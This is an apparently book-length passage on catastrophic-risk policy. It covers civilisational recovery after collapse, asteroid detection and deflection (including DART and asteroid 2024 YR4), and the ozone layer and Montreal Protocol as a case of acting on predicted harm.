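One reason to expect recovery from a collapse is the likely number of survivors. Beckstead thinks it extremely likely that more than one person in 10,000 would survive, which would now mean at least 800,000 people. Most of their houses, farms, roads and mines would remain. Human ancestors survived the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 74,000 years ago without any of these. The populations of the Americas and Polynesia may each have grown from fewer than 100 founders.

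This is good evidence that people would survive, but much weaker evidence that they would rebuild industry, which didn't exist when Toba erupted. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom Beckstead cites, argues that advanced technology grew out of particular habits of science and industry in Europe, and might never have arisen anywhere without them. If he is right, surviving hunters and herders could remain without industry for a very long time.

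The economist Robin Hanson thinks that a very small group would have to retrace most of the path from hunting and gathering through farming to industry. Their machines would soon break down, and they could not make the things their books described. He suggests stocking a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. A hundred people could hardly run a steelworks, but 800,000 could do a great deal if they lived near each other. Spread evenly over the world's countries, they would come to about 4,000 in each.

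Mokyr's argument also concerns how people first invented industry. Survivors would already know that electric motors work and would have millions of them to take apart. This seems a considerable advantage even if most of the motors had rusted, but survivors would have to use it before the people who understood the motors died.

The same dispute arises on a smaller scale over New Zealand. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that it was hard to see why the country would not get through a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions intact. Boyd and Wilson reply that fuel and spare parts would gradually run out, and that each failure would cause others. They agree with him that extinction is unlikely, but they worry that even one of the best-placed countries might be unable to restart industry elsewhere. Their argument is stronger, because Ord's confidence depends on supplies that New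 Zealand does not make.

Existing estimates do little to show how often a collapsed civilisation would recover. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite a report by Pamlin and Armstrong that gives probabilities between 0.00003 and 5 per cent for various scenarios that could eventually lead to irreversible collapse, but those figures also depend on how likely each disaster is to happen. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the chance of recovery an open question. They think resilience may be particularly important to strengthen if collapse is often permanent, but that if recovery is nearly certain, more of the money should go to countering threats that could get past the resilience layer. Six years later, Jehn and colleagues identified many things that seem to help a country cope, but said they lacked the evidence to weigh low inequality against, say, a domestic supply of fertiliser.

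### What recovery cannot replace

The formula for p counts only extinction, so it leaves out the deaths in a catastrophe from which humanity recovers. In the example above, the chance of a global catastrophe is 20 per cent of 25 per cent, or 5 per cent. Suppose that such a catastrophe kills four billion people if it stops short of extinction and all eight billion if it does not. The expected number of deaths is then 220 million. Halving c reduces it to 110 million, whereas halving e reduces it only to 210 million, though both halve the risk of extinction. Someone who cares almost entirely about the far future might be indifferent between the two, but anyone who also cares about people now alive should much prefer prevention if both cost the same.

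Resilience also fails against the overkill threats. Imagine two threats, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe. The first catastrophe would kill everyone one time in ten, and the second would do so every time. The combined risk of extinction is about 1.1 per cent. Shelters and food reserves that halved the first catastrophe's chance of killing everyone would cut the total to 1.05 per cent. Halving the chance that the second catastrophe starts would cut it to 0.6 per cent.

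The survivors could also build a worse society. Jehn and colleagues note that societies tend to become more authoritarian during and after crises. The group that survives a famine might be the one that seized the grain and shot anyone who approached, and it may find it hard to stop ruling by force. A weakened world would also be less able to deal with the next disaster. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that two catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would alone.

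A strong argument for resilience is that prevention usually requires knowing what to prevent. People can't ban a technology that nobody has thought of, but they can store seed that will be useful whatever destroys the harvest. The philosopher Karim Jebari recommends underground refuges partly for this reason. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) similarly suggests studying the aftermath of catastrophes as a single topic, because the aftermath could be much the same for many of them.

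Beckstead doubts that this helps the case for refuges. He argues that nearly all known threats would do too much or too little damage for a bunker to matter, or would do their harm through famine and social collapse, and he sees no reason why unknown threats should be different. His inference is reasonable, though it rests on a short list of disasters people have imagined. But it weakens the case for bunkers much more than the case for resilience in general. If an unforeseen disaster is likely to do its harm through famine or collapse, food, tools and practical knowledge are the right things to prepare.

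*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* grants that preventing nuclear war is the best outcome, but governments and others already spend billions of dollars a year on it. Protecting the world's power grids from solar storms and nuclear electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $100 billion. The next million dollars might therefore do more good if spent on testing foods that almost nobody has tested. That would make resilience a better early investment at the margin while it remains neglected, but prevention would be no less necessary.

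## Asteroid surveys: what should trigger action

It is easier to plan how to prevent an asteroid impact than almost any other threat to humanity. Astronomers can count asteroids, work out their orbits and predict an impact decades ahead. Space agencies have also agreed how likely an impact must be before they warn governments or start planning a mission. For most other threats, people have to guess the risk and then argue about how much risk would justify acting.

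### From an unknown threat to a date

A near-Earth asteroid is one whose orbit around the Sun brings it close to Earth's. To find one, astronomers photograph the same patch of sky several times in a night and look for dots that move against the stars. After a few nights, they can roughly estimate its orbit. Later observations, some by radar, make the orbit accurate enough to project about a century ahead and check whether the asteroid will hit Earth.

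The danger depends mostly on size. According to the National Academies' *Origins, Worlds, and Life* (2023), an asteroid about 20 metres wide hits Earth every 50 to 100 years, and one about 10 kilometres wide, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, hits every 100 million years on average. Asteroids 1 to 2 kilometres wide, which could cause a global catastrophe, hit about once every million years, according to Koenig and Chyba's *Impact Deflection of Potentially Hazardous Asteroids Using Current Launch Vehicles* (2007).

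Astronomers searched for the largest asteroids first. In *Asteroid Impacts and Modern Civilization*, Harris, Boslough and colleagues (2015) report that the surveys had met their goal of finding 90 per cent of the estimated 980 near-Earth objects wider than 1 kilometre. Koenig and Chyba say the search is complete for objects wider than 5 kilometres, and that none of these will hit Earth for as far ahead as anyone can predict their orbits. Gottlieb's scenario, in which an asteroid that would destroy all life is found three years before impact, is therefore very unlikely, though a comet from the outer solar system could still arrive with little notice.

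Astronomers can estimate what share of asteroids they have found, without knowing the total, from how often a new search turns up asteroids already in the catalogue. If 90 of every 100 asteroids that a telescope picks up are already there, the catalogue is probably about 90 per cent complete. The estimate will be too high if some asteroids are hard to see with any telescope.

If kilometre-wide asteroids hit Earth once per million years, the chance of an impact in the next century is about 1 in 10,000. If astronomers find 90 per cent of these asteroids and show that all of them will miss, the estimated chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. The survey improves people's knowledge of the risk without changing any asteroid's path, since the ones found were going to miss anyway. If one had been on course to hit, the survey would have given people decades of warning.

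The search for smaller asteroids is much less complete. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to look for asteroids down to 140 metres across. One of that size could devastate a small country but would not end humanity. By 2025 astronomers had found a little under half of them. Many are dark, and others stay close to the Sun in the sky, where telescopes on the ground cannot see them. The asteroid that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, injuring about 1,500 people, came from the direction of the Sun, and nobody detected it beforehand.

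NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find such objects by the heat they give off. According to JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026), engineers were assembling and testing it in May 2026, for launch no earlier than September 2027. NASA has committed to launching it by June 2028 at a cost of $1.2 billion. Even the earliest launch would come 22 years after Congress gave its order, and the survey will then take several more years.

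### Why the push gets harder each year

Nobody has to destroy an asteroid to stop it from hitting Earth. Earth moves its own width in about seven minutes, so it is enough to make the asteroid reach the crossing point a few minutes early or late. In Ahrens and Harris (1992), in *Near Earth asteroid orbit perturbation and fragmentation*, the necessary push depends on how long before the impact it happens. For a roughly circular orbit and a push along the direction of travel, the formula is

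Δv = R / (3t)

where Δv is the change in the asteroid's speed, R is Earth's radius (6,371 kilometres) and t is the time between the push and the predicted impact.

If a push speeds an asteroid up by one part in a million, its orbit becomes two parts in a million wider and each trip around the Sun takes three parts in a million longer. So although the push sped it up, the asteroid falls further behind its old schedule on every orbit. After a time t, the gap is 3 × Δv × t, where Δv is the change in speed and the 3 comes from the longer trip around the Sun. The asteroid misses Earth once the gap is about as large as Earth's radius.

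A year is about 31.6 million seconds. With one year left, the push must be 6,371,000 / (3 × 31,600,000), or about 0.067 metres per second (6.7 centimetres per second). With ten years left, it need only be 0.67 centimetres per second.

Both figures are too low, because Earth's gravity pulls passing asteroids in. According to Koenig and Chyba, this makes Earth a target with about 1.4 times its real radius, which raises the figures to 9.4 and 0.94 centimetres per second. The formula also becomes unreliable during the asteroid's last trip around the Sun, and on a long, narrow orbit the effect of a push depends on where it happens. *Asteroid Deflection Theory* (Izzo, Olympio and Yam, 2009) gives a more general version of the formula and describes an asteroid that a spacecraft could reach about eight years before a close approach to Earth. If the spacecraft waited three years before it started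 pushing, it would move the asteroid three times as far. The timing of the push should therefore be chosen carefully, but the spacecraft still has to arrive early.

Deflecting an asteroid earlier also takes fewer rockets. Koenig and Chyba took the real orbits of 795 potentially hazardous asteroids, assumed that each was going to hit Earth, and calculated how many heavy spacecraft would have to crash into the asteroid to deflect it. For asteroids 1 kilometre wide, ten launches would be enough in 94 per cent of cases if the spacecraft struck 20 years before the asteroid was due to hit Earth, and two would be enough if they struck 100 years before.

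These years start only when the spacecraft reaches the asteroid, so t is the warning time minus the mission's lead time, flight included. With ten years of warning and a mission that needs five, a government that decides at once has to change the asteroid's speed by about 1.3 centimetres per second. If it spends two years deciding, the figure is 2.2, and if it spends four, it is 6.7. After five years, no push would be large enough. Unlike the sea wall, which was either ready for the storm or not, a deflection mission gets harder with each year of delay, well before it becomes impossible.

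### What DART measured

In September 2022 NASA tested one way to push an asteroid. Its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft of about 580 kilograms into Dimorphos, an asteroid roughly 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. The planners chose a pair because a tiny change in speed would be almost impossible to detect in an orbit around the Sun but easy to detect in Dimorphos's orbit around Didymos, which took 11 hours and 55 minutes. Astronomers on the ground could time that orbit by the dips in brightness as one body passed in front of the other.

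Dimorphos's orbit became about 33 minutes shorter. *On the sensitivity of Apophis' 2029 Earth approach to small asteroid impacts* (2024), citing Cheng and colleagues, gives the change in its speed as 2.70 ± 0.10 millimetres per second. The spacecraft's momentum alone would have changed it by less than 1 millimetre per second. Most of the push came from rock that the crash threw out backwards, much as exhaust drives a rocket.

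By the formula, a push of 2.7 millimetres per second would move an asteroid by one Earth radius in about 25 years. DART showed that the method works, but one such spacecraft would not make a 150-metre asteroid miss Earth if it struck ten years before impact. That would take a push at least two and a half times as large, from a heavier or faster spacecraft or from several spacecraft.

The test also shows how much an asteroid's deflection depends on the rock thrown out by the impact. Koenig and Chyba assumed in their main model that this rock would add at least 3.5 times the spacecraft's momentum. With DART it added roughly 2.6 times, on the usual assumption about the asteroid's density, so their estimates of the number of launches needed may be somewhat optimistic. However, DART hit more slowly than the spacecraft they modeled, and a faster impact throws out more rock relative to the spacecraft's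 momentum. Another asteroid might respond quite differently, as Harris and colleagues warned before the test.

DART was early work, but it did not defend against any particular asteroid. According to Harris and colleagues, the agencies began studying the mission in 2010, twelve years before the crash. If an impact were coming, engineers would surely work faster, and they could now copy a design that has worked.

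### The asteroid that might have hit in 2032

Astronomers discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. Early calculations of its orbit showed that it could hit Earth on 22 December 2032. It was probably between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city but far too small to threaten humanity.

Two bodies that the United Nations endorsed after Chelyabinsk have agreed thresholds for action. The International Asteroid Warning Network warns governments about any asteroid wider than about 10 metres with more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting Earth. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, which consists of space agencies, starts to consider missions when an asteroid wider than about 50 metres has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. The threshold for preparations on the ground, such as evacuation plans,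 is a 10 per cent chance of impact within 20 years.

The chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth passed 1 per cent on 27 January 2025, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). Two days later, the International Asteroid Warning Network sent its first formal warning to the UN's space office. If the asteroid was wider than 50 metres, as seemed likely, it also met the conditions for planning a space mission. The chance peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February, well below the threshold for preparations on the ground, and fell close to zero within a week.

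Astronomers should expect this rise and fall in the estimated chance of impact. At first they knew only that the asteroid would be somewhere along a very long strip of space that included Earth. If every position is equally likely, the chance of an impact is roughly Earth's width divided by the length of the strip. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so a strip of 1.3 million kilometres gives a chance of 1 per cent. If new observations shorten the strip to 410,000 kilometres and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.1 per cent. Later observations may then rule out the part containing Earth, and the chance falls to zero. Most asteroids whose estimated chance reaches 3.1 per cent will miss, but about one in 32 should hit Earth.

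By June 2025, the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon was 4.3 per cent, according to Strickland (2026) in *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*. A lunar impact would have done no serious damage on the ground on Earth, but the debris might have endangered satellites and any astronauts on the Moon. The agreed thresholds concern impacts on Earth, so there was no rule for deciding whether a 4.3 per cent chance of a lunar impact was enough to act on.

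By then the asteroid was too faint for ordinary telescopes, and astronomers generally assumed they would have to wait until 2028 to see it again. But a team found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might pick it up, as ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* recounts. The asteroid was about as bright as an almond at the distance of the Moon. Farnocchia, Burdanov and colleagues report in *JWST observations of asteroid 2024 YR4 rule out a 2032 lunar impact* that the resulting observations made the prediction for 2032 more than 30 times as precise. The asteroid should pass about 21,200 kilometres above the Moon's surface. NASA (2026) stresses that its path had not changed and that the observations only made the estimate of it more precise.

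The asteroid 2024 YR4 is about 61 metres wide and will not hit Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years (Farnocchia, 2026, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*).

### What can wait for evidence

Asteroid surveys should begin before there is any warning, because they produce the warning. To build a spacecraft that can deflect a particular asteroid, engineers need to know where the asteroid will be, how heavy it is and how much time is left, which they can't know until a survey finds it. The spacecraft may also turn out to be unnecessary. If governments had built one like DART, at roughly $325 million, each time an asteroid reached a 1 per cent chance of impact, they would have spent about $32 billion for every asteroid that was going to hit. An asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 would probably come down in the sea or on thinly populated land,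 so evacuation might be a better use of the money. Waiting is useful because it keeps both options open while more observations are made, and a few weeks of them can show whether the asteroid will hit.

This only works if the answer arrives in time. Suppose that the chance of an impact on Earth had stuck at 3 per cent when 2024 YR4 faded from view, and that Webb had not been available. If it responded like Dimorphos, a spacecraft like DART could have changed its speed by about 4 centimetres per second, since it has only about a fifteenth of Dimorphos's mass. Allowing for Earth's gravity, the spacecraft would have had to arrive by about August 2030. A government that started to design it only after seeing the asteroid again in 2028 would have had about two years to build and fly it. It would have been wiser to design the spacecraft in 2025, perhaps build the slow parts, and leave the launch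 until 2028. (Such a hard push might also have broken the asteroid up, which would be another reason to study it beforehand.)

The deadline for deflecting an asteroid can come long before the impact. When an asteroid passes close to Earth, Earth's gravity can bend its orbit into a later collision, but only if it passes through a small region of space called a keyhole. In 2006 astronomers could not rule out that Apophis, an asteroid about 325 metres wide, would pass through a 600-metre keyhole in 2029 and hit Earth in 2036. Moving it by about a kilometre before 2029 would have been enough to prevent this. After that, it would have had to be moved by more than Earth's radius, which *Threat Mitigation* estimates would have taken a push about 30,000 times as large. Later observations showed that Apophis would miss the keyhole, so it was right not to launch anything. But with a deadline like that,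 a 1 per cent chance of impact deserves a much faster response than it would if delay did little harm, and the agreed thresholds do not make this distinction.

The advice to wait before building fails if the warning is too short. *The Effect of Warning Time on the Deflection of Earth-Impacting Asteroids*, a B612 Foundation paper, simulated 10,000 impacting asteroids and suggests that ten years can be enough. However, King (2021) cautions that present and upcoming telescopes cannot guarantee decades of warning. A network of small telescopes might give one week's warning of an asteroid 50 metres wide. People could use that week to evacuate, which is a sensible response to an asteroid that small. A large comet is a much harder case because astronomers might find it only a year or two before impact, and evacuation would not save people from a global catastrophe. To have any chance of stopping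 it, people would need rockets and nuclear explosives already close to ready.

### The deflection dilemma

In *Dangers of asteroid deflection*, the astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994) did not object to searching for asteroids, but they thought it would be a mistake to have a deflection system ready. Anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, and far more asteroids pass near Earth than will ever hit it. Given the history of the twentieth century, they thought catastrophic misuse was more likely than a catastrophic natural impact.

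The arithmetic supports the case against keeping an asteroid deflection system ready before a threat is found. If a kilometre-wide asteroid hits once in a million years, a perfect system would prevent one such impact in that time. Keeping it ready would be worthwhile only if the chance of somebody using it to cause an equally bad impact was below one in a million per year. Now that astronomers have found 90 per cent of these asteroids and ruled them out as threats, the chance of misuse would have to be about ten times lower still, which no government could honestly promise for any weapon.

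One reply is that steering an asteroid onto Earth is much harder than it sounds, even for one like Apophis, which will pass closer in 2029 than many satellites. *On the sensitivity of Apophis' 2029 Earth approach to small asteroid impacts* reports that an impact that year would be possible only if the asteroid's velocity changed by at least 5 centimetres per second, and that only about 5 per cent of directions would work. That is 18 times the change DART produced, in an asteroid with perhaps ten times the mass, so it would take nearly 200 times the momentum. Even then, Apophis is far too small to cause extinction. For an asteroid 10 kilometres wide, Ahrens and Harris thought that even a small deflection would need explosions equivalent to billions of tonnes of TNT.

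This is convincing for spacecraft like DART, but less so for what people may build in a hundred years. Keyholes are also as useful to an attacker as to a defender, since a slight push could send an asteroid through one if the attacker could aim well enough.

Another reply to Sagan and Ostro's worry about misuse is that an asteroid makes a poor weapon. A state that wants to destroy a city has missiles that arrive in half an hour, whereas an asteroid might take years, and astronomers would notice that its orbit had changed. Other states could then push it back. The survey would thus protect against misuse as well as natural impacts, although its catalogue would also show an attacker which asteroids to choose. But the worry does not depend on a rational attacker, and a slow, clumsy weapon might still suit a dictator or a cult that wanted to kill everyone.

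The best reply is to search now and build a deflection system only when there is an asteroid to deflect. The system would then exist for a few years, with the whole world watching, and Koenig and Chyba point out that it would not need nuclear warheads for asteroids up to a kilometre wide. Sagan and Ostro could accept most of this, but it leaves out large comets, which would require a powerful nuclear system before anyone had seen the threat. That system would also be the most dangerous one to own. Since large comets hit so rarely, it seems better to accept the small risk of an impact than to keep such a system ready.

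A well-intentioned deflection could still do harm. If a spacecraft pushed an asteroid too weakly, it would still hit the Earth, but in a different place, and people in one country might die because another had tried to save itself. In 2015 Harris and colleagues wrote that the world was still far from agreeing on who would act, who would pay and who would be responsible for a failure. States could reach such an agreement without building a rocket, and would probably find it easier to do so before an asteroid is discovered, when none of them knows whose territory will be in its path.

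## The ozone layer: acting before the harm was visible

People kept releasing the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer while scientists investigated whether they were harmful. If they were, the damage would grow with each year of research, whereas an asteroid's path stays the same however long astronomers take to study it.

The ozone layer, between about 11 and 50 kilometres up, absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet light. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* explains that this light damages DNA. With less ozone, more people would get skin cancer and cataracts, and crops would suffer.

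### What scientists knew in 1974

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Factories were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main kinds, largely for spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are not flammable and react with almost nothing. This made them safe to use at home, but it also meant that nothing near the ground removed them from the air.

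Molina and Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift upwards for decades until ultraviolet light broke them apart. This would release chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The two chemists soon estimated that production at the then-current rate would eventually destroy 7 to 13 per cent of the world's ozone.

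The evidence consisted of laboratory chemistry, a few measurements of CFCs in the air, and a calculation. Nobody had observed any ozone loss. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were hazardous, but did not think such evidence existed. Rowland later asked what use it was to predict harm if everyone then waited for it to happen.

### Spray cans first

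In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual ozone loss at about 7 per cent, with a possible range of 2 to 20 per cent. On that evidence the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway soon took similar steps. These limits cost little because manufacturers could use other propellants or sell pump sprays, and many Americans had already stopped buying the cans. The limits did not cover refrigerators, where CFCs had no easy substitute.

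This was a reasonable way to act on a half-proven theory, but it worked only for a while, because other uses of CFCs kept growing. By the mid-1980s world production was back near its 1974 peak. Meanwhile, the Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss rose to 16.5 per cent in 1979, then fell to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. A government that had waited for better science would have concluded by 1984 that it had been right to wait.

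Twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. It committed them to research and sharing information, but not to cutting CFCs. It also set up a procedure for agreeing on cuts later.

Two months later, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone levels in October, the southern spring, had fallen by about a third over their station at Halley Bay. NASA's satellites had also recorded the low values, but the software had flagged them as suspect. NASA gives the lowest reading over Antarctica as 194 Dobson units (the standard measure of ozone overhead) in 1979, 154 in 1983 and 124 in 1985. No forecast had included a loss like this. The models had left out reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds, which form in the extreme cold of the polar stratosphere and turn chlorine into a form that attacks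 ozone.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, after the harm to the ozone layer had become visible but before scientists had proved what caused the hole. They strongly suspected CFCs, but the decisive measurements came from aircraft flying through the hole that same month, and NASA announced the first results two weeks after the signing.

### Why half a cut was not enough

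The protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, but the amount in the air would still have kept rising. CFC-12, one of the two main kinds, stays in the atmosphere for about a hundred years on average, so roughly 1 per cent of it breaks down each year. Suppose factories have released the same amount every year for 15 years. The air then holds almost 14 years' worth of releases, and each year it loses about 14 per cent of a year's releases. To stop the total from rising, the factories would have to cut their releases by 86 per cent.

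The protocol required governments to review the limits regularly. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. The first agreement was too weak, but governments could tighten it without negotiating a new treaty.

The same arithmetic shows the lasting effect of delay. If factories released CFC-12 at a steady rate between 1974 and 1987, about 43 per cent of those releases will still be in the air in 2066. Some of the gas also escapes from old insulation and landfills long after its manufacture, according to IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025).

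Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the Montreal Protocol. Yet the amount of these substances over Antarctica did not peak until about 2000, and it has since fallen only about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared. From the adoption of the protocol, the ozone layer will take most of a century to heal.

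A single year's measurement of the ozone hole is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was among the weakest in decades. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) reports that the greatest mass of missing ozone that year was more than 25 per cent below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that holds cold air over Antarctica. The NASA scientist Paul Newman estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as it did in 2000. A government that judged the protocol by 2026 alone might have thought it had failed.

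According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the official 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if policies stayed in place. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) reports that the executive summary of the next assessment has since appeared and that the full report is due at the end of 2026. In November 2026, NOAA and NASA still expected recovery later this century, while The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) put the end of the hole in the 2070s.

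One reason for a later date is that the protocol exempts chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Countries agreed to this because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent of the amount produced would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that emissions of these chemicals are delaying the ozone layer's recovery. Together with space debris, these emissions could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

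### The world without the protocol

Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated what would have happened if nobody had regulated these chemicals. In their model, chemistry, sunlight and winds affect one another, so losing ozone cools the stratosphere, which in turn changes the winds and the chemistry. They assumed that production grew by 3 per cent a year from 1974, making it almost 15 times as large by 2065.

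By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone, and by 2065 it had lost 67 per cent. The polar holes lasted all year. In the tropics, ozone in the lower stratosphere held steady until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years, because the air had become cold enough for the kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060 the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes.

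The sudden tropical collapse is a good reason not to rely on gradual warning. Someone in that world who had watched the tropical lower stratosphere for 70 years would have seen little to worry about.

But the simulation compares the protocol with never acting, and people would hardly have kept making CFCs while two thirds of the ozone layer vanished. A fairer comparison is with acting later. If governments had waited another ten years and production had grown by 3 per cent a year, factories would have made about eleven and a half times their 1987 output over that decade. Most of the CFC-12 they made would still have been in the air 40 years later. The delay would have done serious harm, though far less than the ozone loss in the simulation.

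### When it pays to wait

Suppose a government is deciding whether to restrict a chemical that has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful. Scientists will know for certain in ten years whether it is. Doing without the chemical costs $10 billion a decade. If it is harmful, using it will do $5 billion of damage in the first decade and at least $100 billion in the second, when it will be far more widely used. This example covers only these two decades and ignores discounting.

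If the government waits, it pays nothing unless the chemical turns out to be harmful. In that case it bears the first decade's damage and restricts the chemical in the second. The expected cost is

0.3 × (5 + 10) = $4.5 billion

If it restricts the chemical now, it pays $10 billion in the first decade and has a 30 per cent chance of having to pay again in the second:

10 + 0.3 × 10 = $13 billion

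Waiting is much cheaper. But if the chemical stays in the air for a century, so that the first decade's releases do $50 billion of damage instead of $5 billion, acting now still costs $13 billion, while the cost of waiting rises to 0.3 × (50 + 10), or $18 billion. Early action is then cheaper, even though the chemical is no more likely to be harmful and the scientists will learn just as much.

The result also depends on being able to lift the restriction if the chemical proves harmless. A permanent ban would cost $20 billion, so waiting, at $18 billion, would look better. A restriction that can be lifted costs $13 billion, so the ability to lift it is worth $7 billion. Economists call this option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

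Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, analysed such choices in 1974, the year of Molina and Rowland's paper. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area, such as a valley. Planners who preserve the valley can still build on it later, but they cannot undo the development. If they compare only the average benefits of the two plans and ignore that they will know more later, they will build too often. They should therefore give some extra weight to the choice they can reverse.

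Option value does not always favour protecting the environment, because spending can be irreversible too. If firms in the example had to buy equipment for both decades at once and could not resell it, lifting the ban would save nothing, so the ban would cost the full $20 billion and waiting would be better. The American ban on CFCs in spray cans was attractive partly because companies could have gone back to the old propellants fairly easily, whereas closing a whole industry would have been much harder to undo.

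Another problem with waiting for substitutes to get cheaper was that some of the progress depended on governments first showing that they would act. DuPont looked for alternatives to CFCs in the 1970s but scaled back the search around 1980, when new limits seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation made them worth developing.

### Does the prospect of learning justify caution?

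Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed in 2000 that expecting to learn more about a risk does not always justify being more careful now. In their model, consumption today leaves a stock of pollution that may do damage tomorrow, and people learn more about the damage before choosing how much to consume tomorrow. Better information has two opposing effects. It lets people adjust later, which makes today's pollution less worrying. But it also leads them to risk more on what they learn, so a prudent person sets something aside in case the news is bad.

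For the standard preferences they study, expected learning justifies more caution now only if

P > 2A

A is risk aversion, which measures how much a person dislikes a gamble. P is prudence, which measures how strongly an uncertain future makes her save. In terms of her utility function u, A is −u″/u′ and P is −u‴/u″.

In a common version of the theory, both depend on one number, γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If consumption is c, A is γ/c and P is (1 + γ)/c, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1. Economists often assume a γ between 1 and 4, in which case the prospect of learning is a reason to be slightly less careful today.

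This surprising result assumes that people can make up for earlier pollution by cutting back later. If they cannot cut back far enough, the argument of Arrow, Fisher and Henry again favours caution. CFCs seem to fit this case, because nobody can take the gas back out of the air even after emissions stop. The result is still a useful check on treating scientific uncertainty as enough to justify early action, because the case for acting early also depends on how much people can repair after they learn the truth.

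### Sunstein and the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that people should guard against a serious danger before they are sure it exists. The preamble to the Montreal Protocol refers to "precautionary measures". In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments adopted a mild version of the principle, agreeing that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures. Stronger versions would forbid an activity until its supporters showed it was safe.

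The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing. Acting and not acting both carry risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids both. He thinks people fail to notice this because they focus on the dangers that come most easily to mind and overlook those that a precaution creates.

The history of CFCs supports him. Companies adopted them around 1930 because earlier refrigerants were poisonous or could catch fire, so CFCs looked like the careful choice. Many firms later replaced them with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 countries amended the protocol to reduce those as well. Under a rule that demanded proof of safety, it would have been hard to approve the old refrigerants, CFCs or their replacements.

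Sunstein's objection is much weaker against the Rio version of the precautionary principle, which requires only cost-effective measures and does not treat doubt as proof of danger. He accepts that version as sensible, though it does not specify how much to spend.

He proposes a catastrophic harm precautionary principle for the worst dangers. Under it, regulators should take a possible catastrophe seriously even if it is unlikely, and may pay somewhat more than the expected loss to avoid it, as people do when they buy insurance. If they cannot estimate the probabilities at all, they may sometimes choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. They must still weigh the precaution's cost and any dangers it creates, and look for the cheapest measure that works.

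The principle depends heavily on that last condition. Nobody feared that banning CFC hairspray would cause a catastrophe, so the policy with the least bad worst outcome was easy to pick. The principle helps much less when the precaution could also end in catastrophe, such as going to war to stop a rival from building a weapon. Regulators then still have to judge the probabilities, however roughly.

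### An unusually easy case

The ozone case shows that governments can limit a danger based on a prediction, but several things made this easier than it would be for most existential risks. People knew which chemicals to restrict, so they were less hampered than usual by what Toby Ord calls nearsightedness, our poorer knowledge of distant threats and of what would help. Fairly few companies made the chemicals, and restricting them cost little compared with the harm. Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the US Environmental Protection Agency expected the Montreal Protocol to cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had joined, the United States would have gained over $1 trillion, so it had reason to sign without being generous towards foreigners or future generations.

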